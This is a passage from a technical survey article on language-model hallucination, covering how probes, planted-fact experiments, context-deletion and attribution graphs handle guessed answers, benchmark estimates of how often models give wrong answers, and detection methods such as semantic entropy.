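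In a further test, moving the hidden states of correct answers towards the average hallucinated state raised the probability of hallucination. But that probability came from a classifier trained on hidden states, so the move would raise it almost automatically.

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) sampled 20 completions from Qwen2.5-1.5B for each of 61 prompts. For 27 of the prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two were hallucinated. On eight of these 27, Akarlar copied a hidden state from one run into another at a single layer, with 24 trials per layer. Copying from a hallucinated run into a correct one made the answer wrong in up to 87.5 percent of trials, while copying in the other direction corrected the answer in at most 33.3 percent. Akarlar infers that hallucinations occupy a basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

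A simpler explanation is that copying in a state merely disrupts a run and makes the model start again. Only 10.4 percent of the new completions Akarlar sampled without any intervention were correct, so a restart would usually spoil a correct answer and seldom repair a wrong one. Copying states from unrelated prompts into correct runs would test this, but Akarlar ran such controls only on hallucinated runs.

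Of the 61 prompts, 22 were about invented things, such as the "Edict of Valstrom". The model fabricated an answer to nine of these every time. When prompts were grouped by the model's hidden states before the first word of the completion, 20 of the 22 fell into one cluster, which had an average hallucination rate of 83 percent. The hidden states reflected the kind of prompt, but among the 22 they did not predict which would produce fabrications more often (correlation −0.05).

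The three papers conflict less than their wording suggests. Akarlar, like Liang and colleagues, proposes that the model has no correct attractor for an invented subject. They differ over what happens next, perhaps because their tasks differ. The model has no stored patterns for an identifier such as E001700, but it associates "edict" with typical dates, rulers and decrees, and a completion could settle on those. The claim that hallucinations share regions of their own has the weakest support, because the evidence comes largely from differences between groups of answers that the models probably didn't write.

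### What familiarity leaves out

Ferrando and colleagues describe the known and unknown features as a possible form of self-knowledge. They acknowledge that their labels are imperfect, since a model can guess some attributes of an entity it does not know. A player's nationality or a song's language may be easy to guess from the name, so the "known" label could partly reflect how easy an entity's attributes are to guess.

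The features also depend closely on spelling. "Michael Joordan" activates the unknown-entity feature, although a human reader would see a typo. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made the opposite mistake when it treated names that resembled those of public figures as referring to those figures, but that result concerns the model's behaviour, not its internal features. The studies of the features cover small open models and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all far less capable than the leading models of 2026.

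Recognition also has little effect on a model's answers to direct questions about its knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given entity. Its answers leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities, and steering with the features changed this only somewhat.

A model can be familiar with a subject without knowing a particular fact about it, as the Karpathy example illustrates. Some models also carry information about whether they will answer a particular question correctly. In the chat version of Gemma 2B, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that separates upcoming correct answers from errors with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the feature is active in passages about undisclosed information, such as the unknown cause of a fire.

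Models vary widely in how much of this information they have. Kazei compared probes on hidden states with classifiers that saw only the question and its category. On Kazei's own questions, Qwen's hidden states improved predictions of whether an answer was correct by at most about 3 percentage points. On two public question sets, Llama's improved them by 21 to 25 points, several times the gain for Qwen on the same data. Size does not explain the gap, because a Qwen model larger than Llama did hardly better than the small one. The reason may be that Llama was trained to decline questions it had got wrong, but no experiment has yet compared the same model with and without that training.

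## What do attribution methods do with an answer that has neither source?

Researchers who study where answers come from usually assume two sources, the context and the model's memory, which papers often call "parametric knowledge" because it sits in the model's parameters. A guess comes from neither, but a method with only two possible outputs still assigns it to one of the two sources. Which one depends mostly on how the researchers labelled their examples.

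### Two-class probes

Brink and colleagues trained their probe on data from a pipeline they call AttriWiki. It is meant to produce examples in which the model has only one source available:

1. From 20,000 Wikipedia pages, the researchers take short passages. Another model, GPT-4o mini, picks up to three names from each.
2. They test whether the model under study can produce each name without being shown it. For King Henry III, one prompt asks who was king of England during the Battle of Evesham. Another is a dialogue in which one speaker has forgotten and the other supplies the name. The last is encyclopedia text that breaks off just before the name. If any of the three prompts brings out the name, it counts as known.
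3. If the name is known, GPT-4o mini deletes it from the passage, so the model has to supply it. If it is unknown, it stays in the passage.
4. The model completes a sentence such as "The [description] is called", and the researchers save its hidden states. Completions with known names get the label "memory", and those with unknown names get "context".

This gave 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probe blends the hidden states from all L layers before classifying them:

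h̄ = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_L h_L

The blended probe then applies the simple probe formula to h̄ instead of to a single hidden state. It learns the layer weights α, which are positive and add up to 1, together with its other weights, and outputs the probability that the answer came from memory. At the first token of the answer, a probe that used only the last layer had a macro-F1 of about 0.84, and blending the layers raised this to 0.91–0.92. At the last token of the name, the blended probe reached up to 0.96. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.67, so wording explains part of the result but not most of it.

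The researchers then tried the probe on questions from other datasets:

| What the model had | Expected source | Answers the probe assigned to it |
|---|---|---|
| A paragraph with the answer, which the model could not give without it | Context | 92–99.6% |
| A question and no paragraph | Memory | 95.5–99.6% |
| A known fact and an unrelated paragraph | Memory | 92% |
| An unrelated paragraph that happens to contain the answer | Memory | 72% |

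The last row shows a decoy test, which the researchers report for Llama. A more complex probe, which replaces the linear step with a small neural network, fell to 54 percent on this test, apparently because it had learned to check whether the answer appears in the text. In another test, the model knew the fact and the paragraph also stated it. The probe assigned 87 percent of these answers to the context, so it does more than detect whether a fact is stored.

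None of these tests shows what the probe does with a guess, because the labels don't include a category for guesses. In AttriWiki, a name counts as known if the model produces it in response to any of three prompts. If a model had a 30 percent chance of guessing the name each time and the tries were independent, it would pass with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. A model that consistently guessed the name from a cue would always pass.

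The lenient rule is meant to keep stored facts out of the "context" examples, but it can let guesses into the "memory" examples. When Brink and colleagues looked for words typical of each class, "countries" and "nationalities" stood out among the memory examples, which hints that this happened. Models know many facts about countries, but countries and nationalities are also among the easiest answers to guess.

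The test without a paragraph has a similar problem. Brink and colleagues reason that an answer given without supporting text must come from memory. They therefore count "memory" as the right label even when the model makes something up, so a score of 99 percent can't show that the probe separates recall from invention.

This may also be one reason models make many errors even when the probe finds that they used the right source. Some of these "memory" answers could be guesses, while others could be false facts the model learned. Brink and colleagues conclude that attribution is one diagnostic among several and can't detect every error.

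In the paper's opening example, based on a case that Air Canada lost, a chatbot promises a customer a refund under a rule that never existed. If the chatbot made the rule up, both of the probe's possible outputs would be wrong.

Two classes may be enough for many applications. Brink and colleagues suggest using the probe in systems that retrieve documents, to detect when a model has ignored the evidence and trigger a check. For that purpose, "memory" only has to mean "not from the document", which covers guesses as well as recalled facts. But they also suggest showing the source to chatbot users. A user who reads "from memory" will reasonably assume that the model remembers something, even when it guessed, so "not from the context" would be a more accurate label.

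### Experiments that plant a false fact

Another way to separate context from memory is to make them disagree. A researcher asks a model for the capital of Poland, then asks again after stating that the capital of Poland is London. Answering "London" suggests the model used the context, while "Warsaw" suggests it used memory. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, credit Longpre and colleagues (2021) with formalising this kind of conflict and providing a framework to study it.

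The model can also give a third answer, such as "Berlin", that matches neither source. Anyone studying guesses could start with these answers, but researchers have treated them as a nuisance.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, discard answers that have neither source. They first ask a model to complete a sentence about a subject and count its answer as knowledge, even if the answer is false. They note that false answers occur when the subject is unpopular and the model saw too few examples of it in training. Models guess under those conditions, so this step can count guesses as knowledge. The researchers remove cases in which the answer resembles the subject's name, such as Princeton University Press being in Princeton, but this leaves other cues, such as the nationality that a person's name suggests.

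They then plant an answer that the model considers very unlikely, such as "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan", and ask again. If the new answer matches neither the planted one nor the original, they label it "Not Defined" and drop it. They give three examples:

| Question | Original answer | Planted answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Harney County | Oregon | Taiwan | Burns |
| Continent of Craiova | Europe | India | Romania |
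| Citizenship of Lisa Appignanesi | the UK | Finland | France |

These leftover answers have little in common, and they can't be treated as a class of unsourced answers. Burns is the seat of Harney County, so the experiment discards a correct answer and keeps a wrong one as the model's knowledge. The question about Craiova asks for a continent, but the model answers with Romania, the country Craiova is in. The planted sentence also gives a country instead of a continent, so the model may have copied the type of answer and recalled the country itself, which would make the answer a blend of both sources. Only "France" might be a plain guess, and it could also be a half-remembered detail of the writer's life.

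Tighidet and colleagues excluded the third answers, those with neither source, and then trained a probe to distinguish answers drawn from the prompt from those drawn from stored knowledge. Its accuracy reached 87 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance. Brink and colleagues' probe scored higher on conflicts of this kind (a macro-F1 of 0.77 to 0.81, compared with 0.64 to 0.76), but that comparison also leaves out the third answers.

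A stricter procedure makes third answers impossible. Fouilhé and colleagues, who tested 31 models, classified the responses in two ways. One lets the model write up to ten tokens and looks for either answer in the text. The other compares only two probabilities:

label = whichever of the memorised and the planted answer has the higher P(answer | prompt)

The two methods agree closely on how often models use memory (correlation of about 0.98) but less well on how often they use the context (0.73). Fouilhé and colleagues explain that models sometimes write a third answer, which comparing probabilities cannot assign to either source. Unrelated text between the planted fact and the question makes third answers more likely.

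A forced choice can also make a model appear to know something it never shows, because the comparison picks one answer even when the model would never have given either. Without any planted fact, GPT-2 and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters named none of the book authors correctly. When the choice was between the right author and a random wrong one, they still favoured the right one at least half the time. Chance alone would give half, and a higher share could come from a weak association between a title and a type of name.

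Even for well-known facts, whether a model relies on context or memory depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. After a false statement about a capital, Qwen3-14B favoured the memorised capital in 0 percent of cases when the prompt was a plain question, and in 95 percent when it began "Of course, the capital of".

Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, keep answers that have neither source. They tested models that take both images and text with false statements about celebrities, buildings and artworks, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Tokyo. Another language model then sorted each response into "parametric", "contextual" or "neither". Refusals also count as "neither", so an honest "I don't know" gets the same label as an invented architect.

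The "neither" class was small, with fewer than 10 percent of responses in an experiment where the researchers stopped the model from passing information from the false statement to the subject's name. This is weak evidence of how often models guess, because the researchers had kept only facts that the model had already recalled correctly. Of nearly 38,000 pairs of a subject and a false statement, no more than 2,600 remained for any model. The filter makes sense for studying conflicts with memory, which can't occur unless the model has a memory of the fact, but it removes the questions that models are most likely to answer with a guess. Paraselli and colleagues use the class only to check that their interventions have not disrupted the model.

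### Removing parts of the context

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, in *ContextCite*, measure the influence of the context directly by deleting parts of it. Their method works on one response at a time:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Make a number of shortened versions, each of which keeps every sentence with probability one half.
3. For each version, calculate the probability P that the model would give its original response.
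4. Fit a linear formula that predicts P from which sentences are present.

The formula is:

log [P / (1 − P)] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is the sentence's score, and the fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero. In one example, Llama-3-8B used a 98-sentence article to answer a question about the weather in Antarctica in January. After only 32 deletion runs, two sentences about temperatures had scores of 58.1 and 33.9, and the next highest score was 3.1.

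If no sentence has a high score, Cohen-Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model used knowledge from its training. But a guess would look the same, since deleting sentences that the model did not use changes nothing. They also describe two situations in which the scores can be low although the answer does come from the context:

- **The answer follows from an earlier part of the response.** A model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age depends on the first sentence, which stays in place during the deletions, so the document may get no credit for it.
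- **Several sentences contain the same information.** The response changes only if all of them are missing, which a linear formula may not capture.

When an attribution method scores parts of a document by deleting them, low scores everywhere can mean that the model recalled, guessed or derived the answer, or that the document repeats the information, so deleting one copy has little effect. The method doesn't delete anything from the question, so if a model infers a nationality from a name in the question, the name gets no score even though it is a cause of the answer.

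Deletion is much better suited to blended answers. When a sentence about a Honda Civic makes Llama-3 give Japanese as the original language of a film, deleting that sentence should make "Japanese" less likely, so the sentence should get a high score. A reader would then see that it has nothing to do with the film. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the same reasoning when they check whether the highest-scoring sentences support a statement and treat a lack of support as a warning. A high score without support points to a blend or a misreading. This check can't be used on a statement for which no sentence scores high.

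The cost is about 32 times that of generating the response, which may be too much for routine use.

### Comparing runs with and without the document

Deletion cannot detect memory if the model would have given the same answer anyway. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, address the case in which a document repeats something the model saw in training, so that reading and recalling produce the same text. They run the model once with the document and once without it, and compare the hidden states at the last token:

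s(ℓ) = (h_with(ℓ) − h_without(ℓ)) · v(ℓ)

At layer ℓ, v(ℓ) is the direction along which these differences vary most across 100 sample passages. A classifier then uses the scores s from several layers, and some simpler measures that add little, to predict whether the document was in the training data.

On 250 Wikipedia passages, scores based on hidden states had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.95 across nine models. The best methods that used only the probability of the text had 0.55 to 0.60. On a dataset of books, the hidden-state scores had 0.84 to 0.97 for the three models tested, but on another benchmark, MIMIR, they did no better than chance (0.48 to 0.55).

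Yu and colleagues attribute the failure to MIMIR's construction, in which documents inside and outside the training data come from different collections. This explanation is not very convincing, because the books are also divided by collection and the method worked on them. The classifier may partly detect dates. In the main test, the passages the models had seen came from before March 2017 and the unseen ones from after February 2018. A control with passages on similar topics lowered the scores only a little, but those passages could still differ in date.

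Even if the method perfectly detects whether a model saw a document in training, it does not identify the source of an answer. The model may have seen the document in training but still read the answer from the context, or it may have learned the same fact elsewhere without ever seeing the document. Yu and colleagues state that their method does not prove which source an individual answer came from.

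The method is even less useful for identifying guesses. It labels whole documents, so if a model takes one detail from a passage and makes up another, both get the same label. To determine which source a model used, rather than which it was exposed to, Yu and colleagues propose experiments that force the model to use either the context or its memory. These would make the two labels more reliable, but neither label would cover a guess.

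### Tracing the path to the answer

Attribution graphs don't sort answers into classes, so a person has to interpret each one. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used these graphs to study refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built each graph from a replacement model, in which 30 million features replace the neurons of the MLP sublayers. They kept the original model's attention patterns and added "error nodes" for whatever the features fail to reproduce. They then removed the less important connections and grouped related features by hand.

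One attribution graph shows how a model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it derived the answer from two stored facts. The model also had a shortcut that skipped the intermediate step, so an answer can have more than one route at once, and no single label can describe that.

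When a model guesses a country from a person's name, an attribution graph could show a path from the form of the name to the country, without any features for the person. This would be much more informative than the label "memory". The graph could also show whether information from the name reaches the end of the sentence through the words in between.

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge most of the method's serious limits. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. They call the published examples "undoubtedly a biased sample". Because a graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about the original model until an intervention confirms it.

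These limits matter more for guesses than for recalled facts. A researcher needs to find features for the subject to identify recall, but must establish that no such features took part to identify a guess. A feature missing from the graph may not be among the 30 million, or its effect may be hidden in an error node, which nobody can interpret. The attention patterns are also fixed, so a graph doesn't explain why the model took information from the name.

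### One guess, five methods

Suppose someone asks a model what country Kye Ji-Su is a citizen of, and the model answers "South Korea" based only on the name. The table compares this answer with "Sweden" for Astrid Lindgren's country of birth, which we assume the model recalls. The verdicts are inferences from how the methods work, not published results.

| Method | "Sweden" for Lindgren (recalled) | "South Korea" for Kye Ji-Su (guessed) |
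|---|---|---|
| Two-class probe | Memory | Probably memory |
| Planted false fact | Memory, if the model keeps its answer | Memory, if the model keeps its answer |
| Removing parts of the context | No high scores, taken as memory | No high scores, taken as memory |
| With and without the document | Whether the model saw the document in training | Whether the model saw the document in training |
| Attribution graph | Path through features for Lindgren | Path from the form of the name to Korea, if the graph succeeds |

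The first four methods give the same result for both answers. The probe's classification of the guess is only probable because its training data included no labelled guesses, and a classifier can behave unpredictably on inputs unlike its training examples.

The planted fact might be that Kye Ji-Su is a citizen of Norway. Tighidet and colleagues would count the model's original answer, "South Korea", as its knowledge. If the model then switched to "Norway", they would label the answer "context", and if it switched to "Japan", they would discard the case. Paraselli and colleagues would exclude this case earlier, because they require the original answer to match a known fact, and there is none about an invented person.

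The two methods that depend on a document have nothing to analyse if the prompt contains only the question. The table therefore covers prompts that also include an unrelated document. If one extended the deletion method to the words of the question, "Kye Ji-Su" would probably get a high score, but so would "Lindgren", because a model needs the name whether it is recalling a fact or guessing from the name.

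Only the attribution graph could tell the two answers apart, but it requires the most work and fails most often. It would also be hard to interpret for Lindgren, because her name itself suggests Sweden. The graph might show both a path through features that represent her and a path from the form of her name, and a researcher would have to determine which mattered more.

### What a third class would need

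None of these five methods trains a class for unsourced answers. Saynova and colleagues come closest with a small neural network trained on causal-tracing results, which has separate classes for unstable guesses and cue-based guesses. However, it has no class for answers taken from a document, and classifying each answer requires many runs of the model.

One could combine the two approaches by adding guesses about invented people to AttriWiki's examples and training a probe on all three classes. The hard part would be making sure that the probe learns to recognise guessing and not something that merely accompanies it:

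- **Familiarity.** If every guess is about an invented person and every recalled fact about a famous one, the probe can succeed by detecting unfamiliar names. The data would also need guesses about familiar subjects, such as the paper that Claude wrongly credited to Andrej Karpathy, and recalled facts about obscure ones.
- **Type of answer.** Countries are easier to guess than names of people. Both classes should contain the same kinds of question and answer, and a classifier that sees only the text should fail to separate them.
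- **Confidence.** Models are often less certain when they guess. A probe that measures only uncertainty would miss confident guesses, so the classes should contain answers of similar probability.
- **Leftovers.** Refusals, derived answers and correct answers that the researchers did not expect (such as "Burns") need labels of their own, or they will end up among the guesses.

Guesses about familiar subjects would be the hardest to collect, because researchers would have to show that the model had not stored the particular fact, and they can only partly show this for a real subject.

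A single label may also be the wrong output. Blended answers use both the context and stored facts, and Claude found "Austin" by two routes at once. It might be better to give each answer two scores, one for how much it depends on the context and one for how much it depends on a stored fact about the subject. A guess would score low on both. A blended answer would also score high on context, so a high context score would still require checking that the text supports the answer. Deletion already provides something close to the context score, but none of the five methods provides the stored-fact score automatically.

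Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. To add a new model to AttriWiki, Brink and colleagues spent $2.33 on GPT-4o mini and at most about ten hours on one graphics processor. Once trained, their probe adds almost no computation per answer, because it uses hidden states that the model computes anyway.

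## How often do models give such answers?

No study has counted unsourced answers directly. Researchers would have to show, for each answer, right or wrong, that neither the context nor a stored fact produced it, and no existing method does that reliably. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that most report a single error rate without separating kinds of error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work did.

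Natural errors are also hard to collect. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* that natural errors are infrequent, unpredictable, expensive to label and different from model to model, so the team created artificial ones instead. The "neither" class in experiments with planted false facts can't substitute for natural errors, because it includes refusals and leaves out the questions on which models are most likely to guess. The remaining evidence consists of partial measures, mostly of different models.

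### Wrong answers under the rewording test

Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions from two public sets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The models had no documents to consult. The table covers only questions that the models did not answer correctly when given the original prompt, with about ten variants of each question.

| Label | All instructions ask for an answer only | One instruction allows "I don't know" |
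|---|---|---|
| Misrecalled answer | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

For more than half of these questions, some other wording or setting brought out the correct answer.

The share of answers labeled as confabulations falls from 36 to 4 percent because one uncertain response under any condition is enough to relabel a confabulation. The original prompt is the same in both columns, and the model may still have answered it with a confident invention. The 32-point difference therefore doesn't measure how often a user would have seen the model admit ignorance.

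Neither confabulation figure measures the number of unsourced answers. The confabulations can include learned misconceptions, some misrecalled answers are also unsourced, and the test leaves out guesses that were right the first time.

### Wrong attempts by current models

For recent models, the most useful figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall run by an independent benchmarking firm. Its questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities, and models lose nothing by declining to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" ignores correct answers:

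rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported a rate of 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Google's models guessed far less, with rates of 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

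A rate of 59 percent does not mean that 59 percent of all answers are wrong. The firm also publishes each model's accuracy and a net score, which is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. Any two of these three figures determine the third:

net score = accuracy − rate × (1 − accuracy)

This makes it possible to fill in the missing values for three models. Those marked "about" are calculated from rounded figures.

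| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers, as a share of questions not answered correctly | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% | about 22% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | 11% | about 5% |

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model Artificial Analysis listed at the start of November, but it gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon. Storing more facts and declining to answer when a fact is missing are evidently separate abilities. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0 percent, and on an earlier version of the test the firm recorded the lowest rate, 1 percent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

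Rates can change quickly between versions of a model. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51 percent, compared with 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed public questions and those that had become too easy, revised others and added new ones, so the later figure of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't show that guessing has increased.

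OpenAI reported a much lower hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra, 4.2 percent, down from 12.2 percent, according to The Next Web (2026). Part of the gap could come from including correct answers in the total. But a model that fails to answer a third of the questions correctly, and gives wrong answers to half of those, is still wrong about 17 percent of the time. So OpenAI's questions were probably easier, or its test counted something smaller than a whole answer, such as single claims in a long response.

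Artificial Analysis describes its rate as a model's tendency to guess when it does not know the answer. That goes further than the measurement, because a wrong attempt can have a source:

- The model may have learned a false claim, such as that Edison invented the light bulb.
- It may have recalled a fact that was true when its training data ended and has changed since.
- It may have recalled the right facts and made a mistake in combining them.

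The model may also have stored the correct answer but failed to produce it, as Llama and Gemma did in most of their errors. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the test gives models each of its 3,000 questions once, so it cannot show whether another wording would have helped.

### Packages and people that do not exist

Questions about invented things avoid much of this uncertainty, because there is no fact to recall. For *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 programming requests that no correct code can satisfy as stated, or for which a standard solution looks right but is wrong. Some name a software package that nobody has published, and others ask for an algorithm that is mathematically impossible. The researchers gave these requests, along with 91 similar but solvable ones, to 17 open-weight models with 6.7 billion to 671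 billion parameters. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged the responses, and its judgments matched human labels on 130 of 138 examples.

The models produced ungrounded code for 54 percent of the 270 requests and refused 31 percent. Most of the other responses avoided the trap in other ways, such as correcting a misspelled package name. Of the ungrounded responses, 66 percent (about 36 percent of all responses) were confident fabrications with no warning. In the rest, the model warned that the thing might not exist but wrote the code anyway, solved a different task without saying so, or returned something unusable.

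These totals include the mathematically impossible tasks, on which a model can fail through bad reasoning. The results for nonexistent packages and features are more relevant here, and they improve less with size:

| Request | Models with up to 7 billion parameters | Models with at least 80 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretically impossible task | 84% ungrounded | 32% ungrounded |
| Nonexistent package or feature | 88% ungrounded | 61% ungrounded |

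This fits Kalai and Vempala's distinction between systematic and arbitrary facts. A model can learn the rule that makes an algorithm impossible, but no rule determines whether someone has published a package called "dotenv-vault-lite".

When the researchers asked for help with that package, 16 of the 17 models responded as if it existed. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest, supplied an installation command, configuration options and a security tip. The options (a file path, an encoding and a debug switch) are those of the real package dotenv, so the response looks more like a blend of real and invented details than a complete invention. MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest overall rate of ungrounded responses, attributed another nonexistent package to Microsoft. If an attacker publishes malicious code under such a name, anyone who follows the model's instructions could install it.

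These results come closer than any others to counting unsourced answers, but they do not measure how often such answers occur in ordinary use. The researchers designed the requests to mislead, and each request about an invented package presupposes that the package exists, whereas developers usually ask about real packages. The benchmark also excludes the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

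A November 2026 study by Qiu and colleagues measured how well models detect fabrications, rather than how often they produce them. The researchers wrote 1,000 encyclopedia-style passages, half in English and half in Chinese, about things that do not exist. They asked 14 models whether each passage contained a hallucination and allowed "uncertain" as an answer. Stronger models, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, often chose "uncertain" for the English passages and so flagged fewer of them as hallucinations. Some smaller models gave more definite answers and flagged more.

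"Uncertain" is a reasonable verdict, since a model that does not recognise a name cannot easily tell whether the subject is invented or just obscure. The test measures how models judge a text that someone else made up, so it doesn't show how often they would make up such a text themselves.

### From error rates to a rough estimate

Even combined, these figures leave the frequency of such answers largely unknown. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and misses 400. If it gives a wrong answer to 59 percent of the missed questions, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, it gives 236 wrong answers. For the other 164, it gives a partial answer or none.

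The shares from the rewording test can then divide the 236 into confabulations and misrecalled answers. All 236 are committed answers, so the calculation leaves out expressed uncertainty:

236 × 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.62) ≈ 87 confabulations

236 × 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.64) ≈ 14 confabulations

The first result uses the labels from answer-only instructions, and the second uses those from the scheme that allows "I don't know".

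Some guesses will also have been right, and these are among the 600 correct answers. If each guess succeeds with probability p, then

lucky guesses = wrong guesses × p / (1 − p)

An assumed p of 10 percent means one lucky guess for every nine wrong ones. The last row of the table counts every wrong attempt as a guess, based on a literal reading of Artificial Analysis' description.

| Assumption | Wrong guesses | Lucky guesses | Total per 1,000 questions |
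|---|---|---|---|
| Labels when "I don't know" is allowed | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| Labels from answer-only instructions | 87 | 10 | 97 |
| Every wrong attempt is a guess | 236 | 26 | 262 |

None of these totals is an estimate for a real model, because the rate of wrong attempts comes from one of the strongest models of late 2026, the labels come from two small older models that answered different questions, and the 10 percent is an assumption. The same 236 wrong answers are compatible with 16 unsourced answers or with 262, depending on how one assumes the model produced them.

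The figures also depend on the hit rate, the share of guesses that happen to be right. It is probably well below 10 percent for exact dates and much higher for nationalities. At 50 percent, the middle row would rise from 97 to 174.

An accuracy score includes lucky guesses, so it overstates what a model knows. In the CounterFact audit, a surface cue could have produced about two fifths of GPT-2 XL's correct answers. The effect is smaller on a test with open questions, where guesses are rarely right. Ten lucky guesses would be less than 2 percent of the model's 600 correct answers.

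Lucky guesses can still affect comparisons between models. Fable 5.1's accuracy is about nine percentage points higher than Gemini 4 Carbon's. If 10 percent of guesses were correct, the number of wrong answers each model gave would imply that luck added at most about 2.4 points to Fable's accuracy and about half a point to Carbon's. Luck would then explain roughly two of the nine points. Carbon may also lose some points by declining questions it would have answered correctly.

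A model that stops guessing loses the guesses that would have been right, so its accuracy should fall slightly unless it also learns more. Artificial Analysis notes that reducing hallucinations has lowered some models' accuracy. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was 4 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's, even though its rate of wrong attempts was 41 points lower, so it must have recalled or worked out more answers than its predecessor.

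### What moves the rate

Models can answer fewer questions from memory when the questions ask about rarer facts. Kim and colleagues attribute confabulation to facts that are missing from the training data, such as recent events, and to facts that are in the data but poorly learned. The nanochat models are less accurate when few training documents contain the answer, which fits this account.

Kalai and Vempala give a theoretical reason to expect such answers. They prove, under certain assumptions, that a model whose probabilities match actual frequencies must make up arbitrary facts at a rate close to, or above, the share of such facts that occur exactly once in its training data. The result concerns models that generate text freely, so it does not apply directly to a chat model that can decline a question.

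Artificial Analysis' rate largely removes the effect of rarity, because it covers only questions the model failed to answer correctly. A set of questions about famous people and a set about obscure people could produce the same rate but very different numbers of wrong answers.

When a model doesn't know a fact, how often it guesses depends on how readily it declines to answer. Llama and Gemma confabulated less in the rewording test, which shows that they can express uncertainty about most of these questions. It doesn't show that they would do so whenever they were allowed to.

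In Dasu and colleagues' benchmark, only one of 1,547 responses to the solvable requests was a wrongful refusal. Models therefore don't seem to be refusing too much already, which might have explained why they don't refuse more often.

Dasu and colleagues found that phrasing a task as routine work rather than as a question raised the rate of ungrounded code by 21 percentage points. Models detected a misspelled package name 86 percent of the time, but when an invented name looked correctly spelled, they produced fabricated code 94 percent of the time. Apparently, a visible typo triggers a check against a real name that a plausible invented name does not.

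In that benchmark, the choice of request explained 34 percent of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of model explained only 15 percent. Of the 270 requests, 33 misled at least 16 of the 17 models. Replacing a few dozen requests could therefore change the overall rate considerably, even with the same models.

Error rates also depend on the type of answer. Qiu and colleagues found particularly high error rates for numbers and dates in text written by models. Models will probably give more wrong answers on a benchmark where most of the answers are years than on one where they are countries, partly because a guessed country is more likely to be right.

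## Can detectors catch these answers?

Researchers build most detectors to find wrong answers rather than unsourced ones, and they train or test them on answers marked right or wrong. A lucky guess such as "French" for Jean Marais counts as a right answer, so flagging it counts as a false alarm. The results therefore show only how well detectors catch wrong guesses.

Detectors mainly use the variation among a model's repeated answers to the same question, the probability it assigns to the words of its answer, and its hidden states.

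### How the signals work

Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, measures disagreement. The model answers the same question several times with some randomness in decoding. A second model then groups the answers that mean the same thing, so "Ohio" and "the state of Ohio" go together. If p(c) is the share of answers in group c, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

If a model is asked ten times where Joseph Clay came from and answers Ohio four times, Virginia three times and Texas three times, H is about 1.09. If it answers Ohio every time, H is 0.

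SelfCheckGPT applies the same idea to longer responses. The model writes one response and then N more to the same prompt. A classifier estimates how likely each of the extra responses is to contradict a given sentence of the first one, and the sentence's score is the average:

S(sentence) = (1/N) Σ P(response n contradicts the sentence)

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), a large comparison of detectors, uses ten extra responses, which takes far more computation than methods that need only one.

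Output probabilities cost almost nothing, because the model computes them anyway. The simplest score is the average log-probability of the answer's T tokens, which Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, write as

LogProb = (1/T) Σ log P(token t | prompt and earlier tokens)

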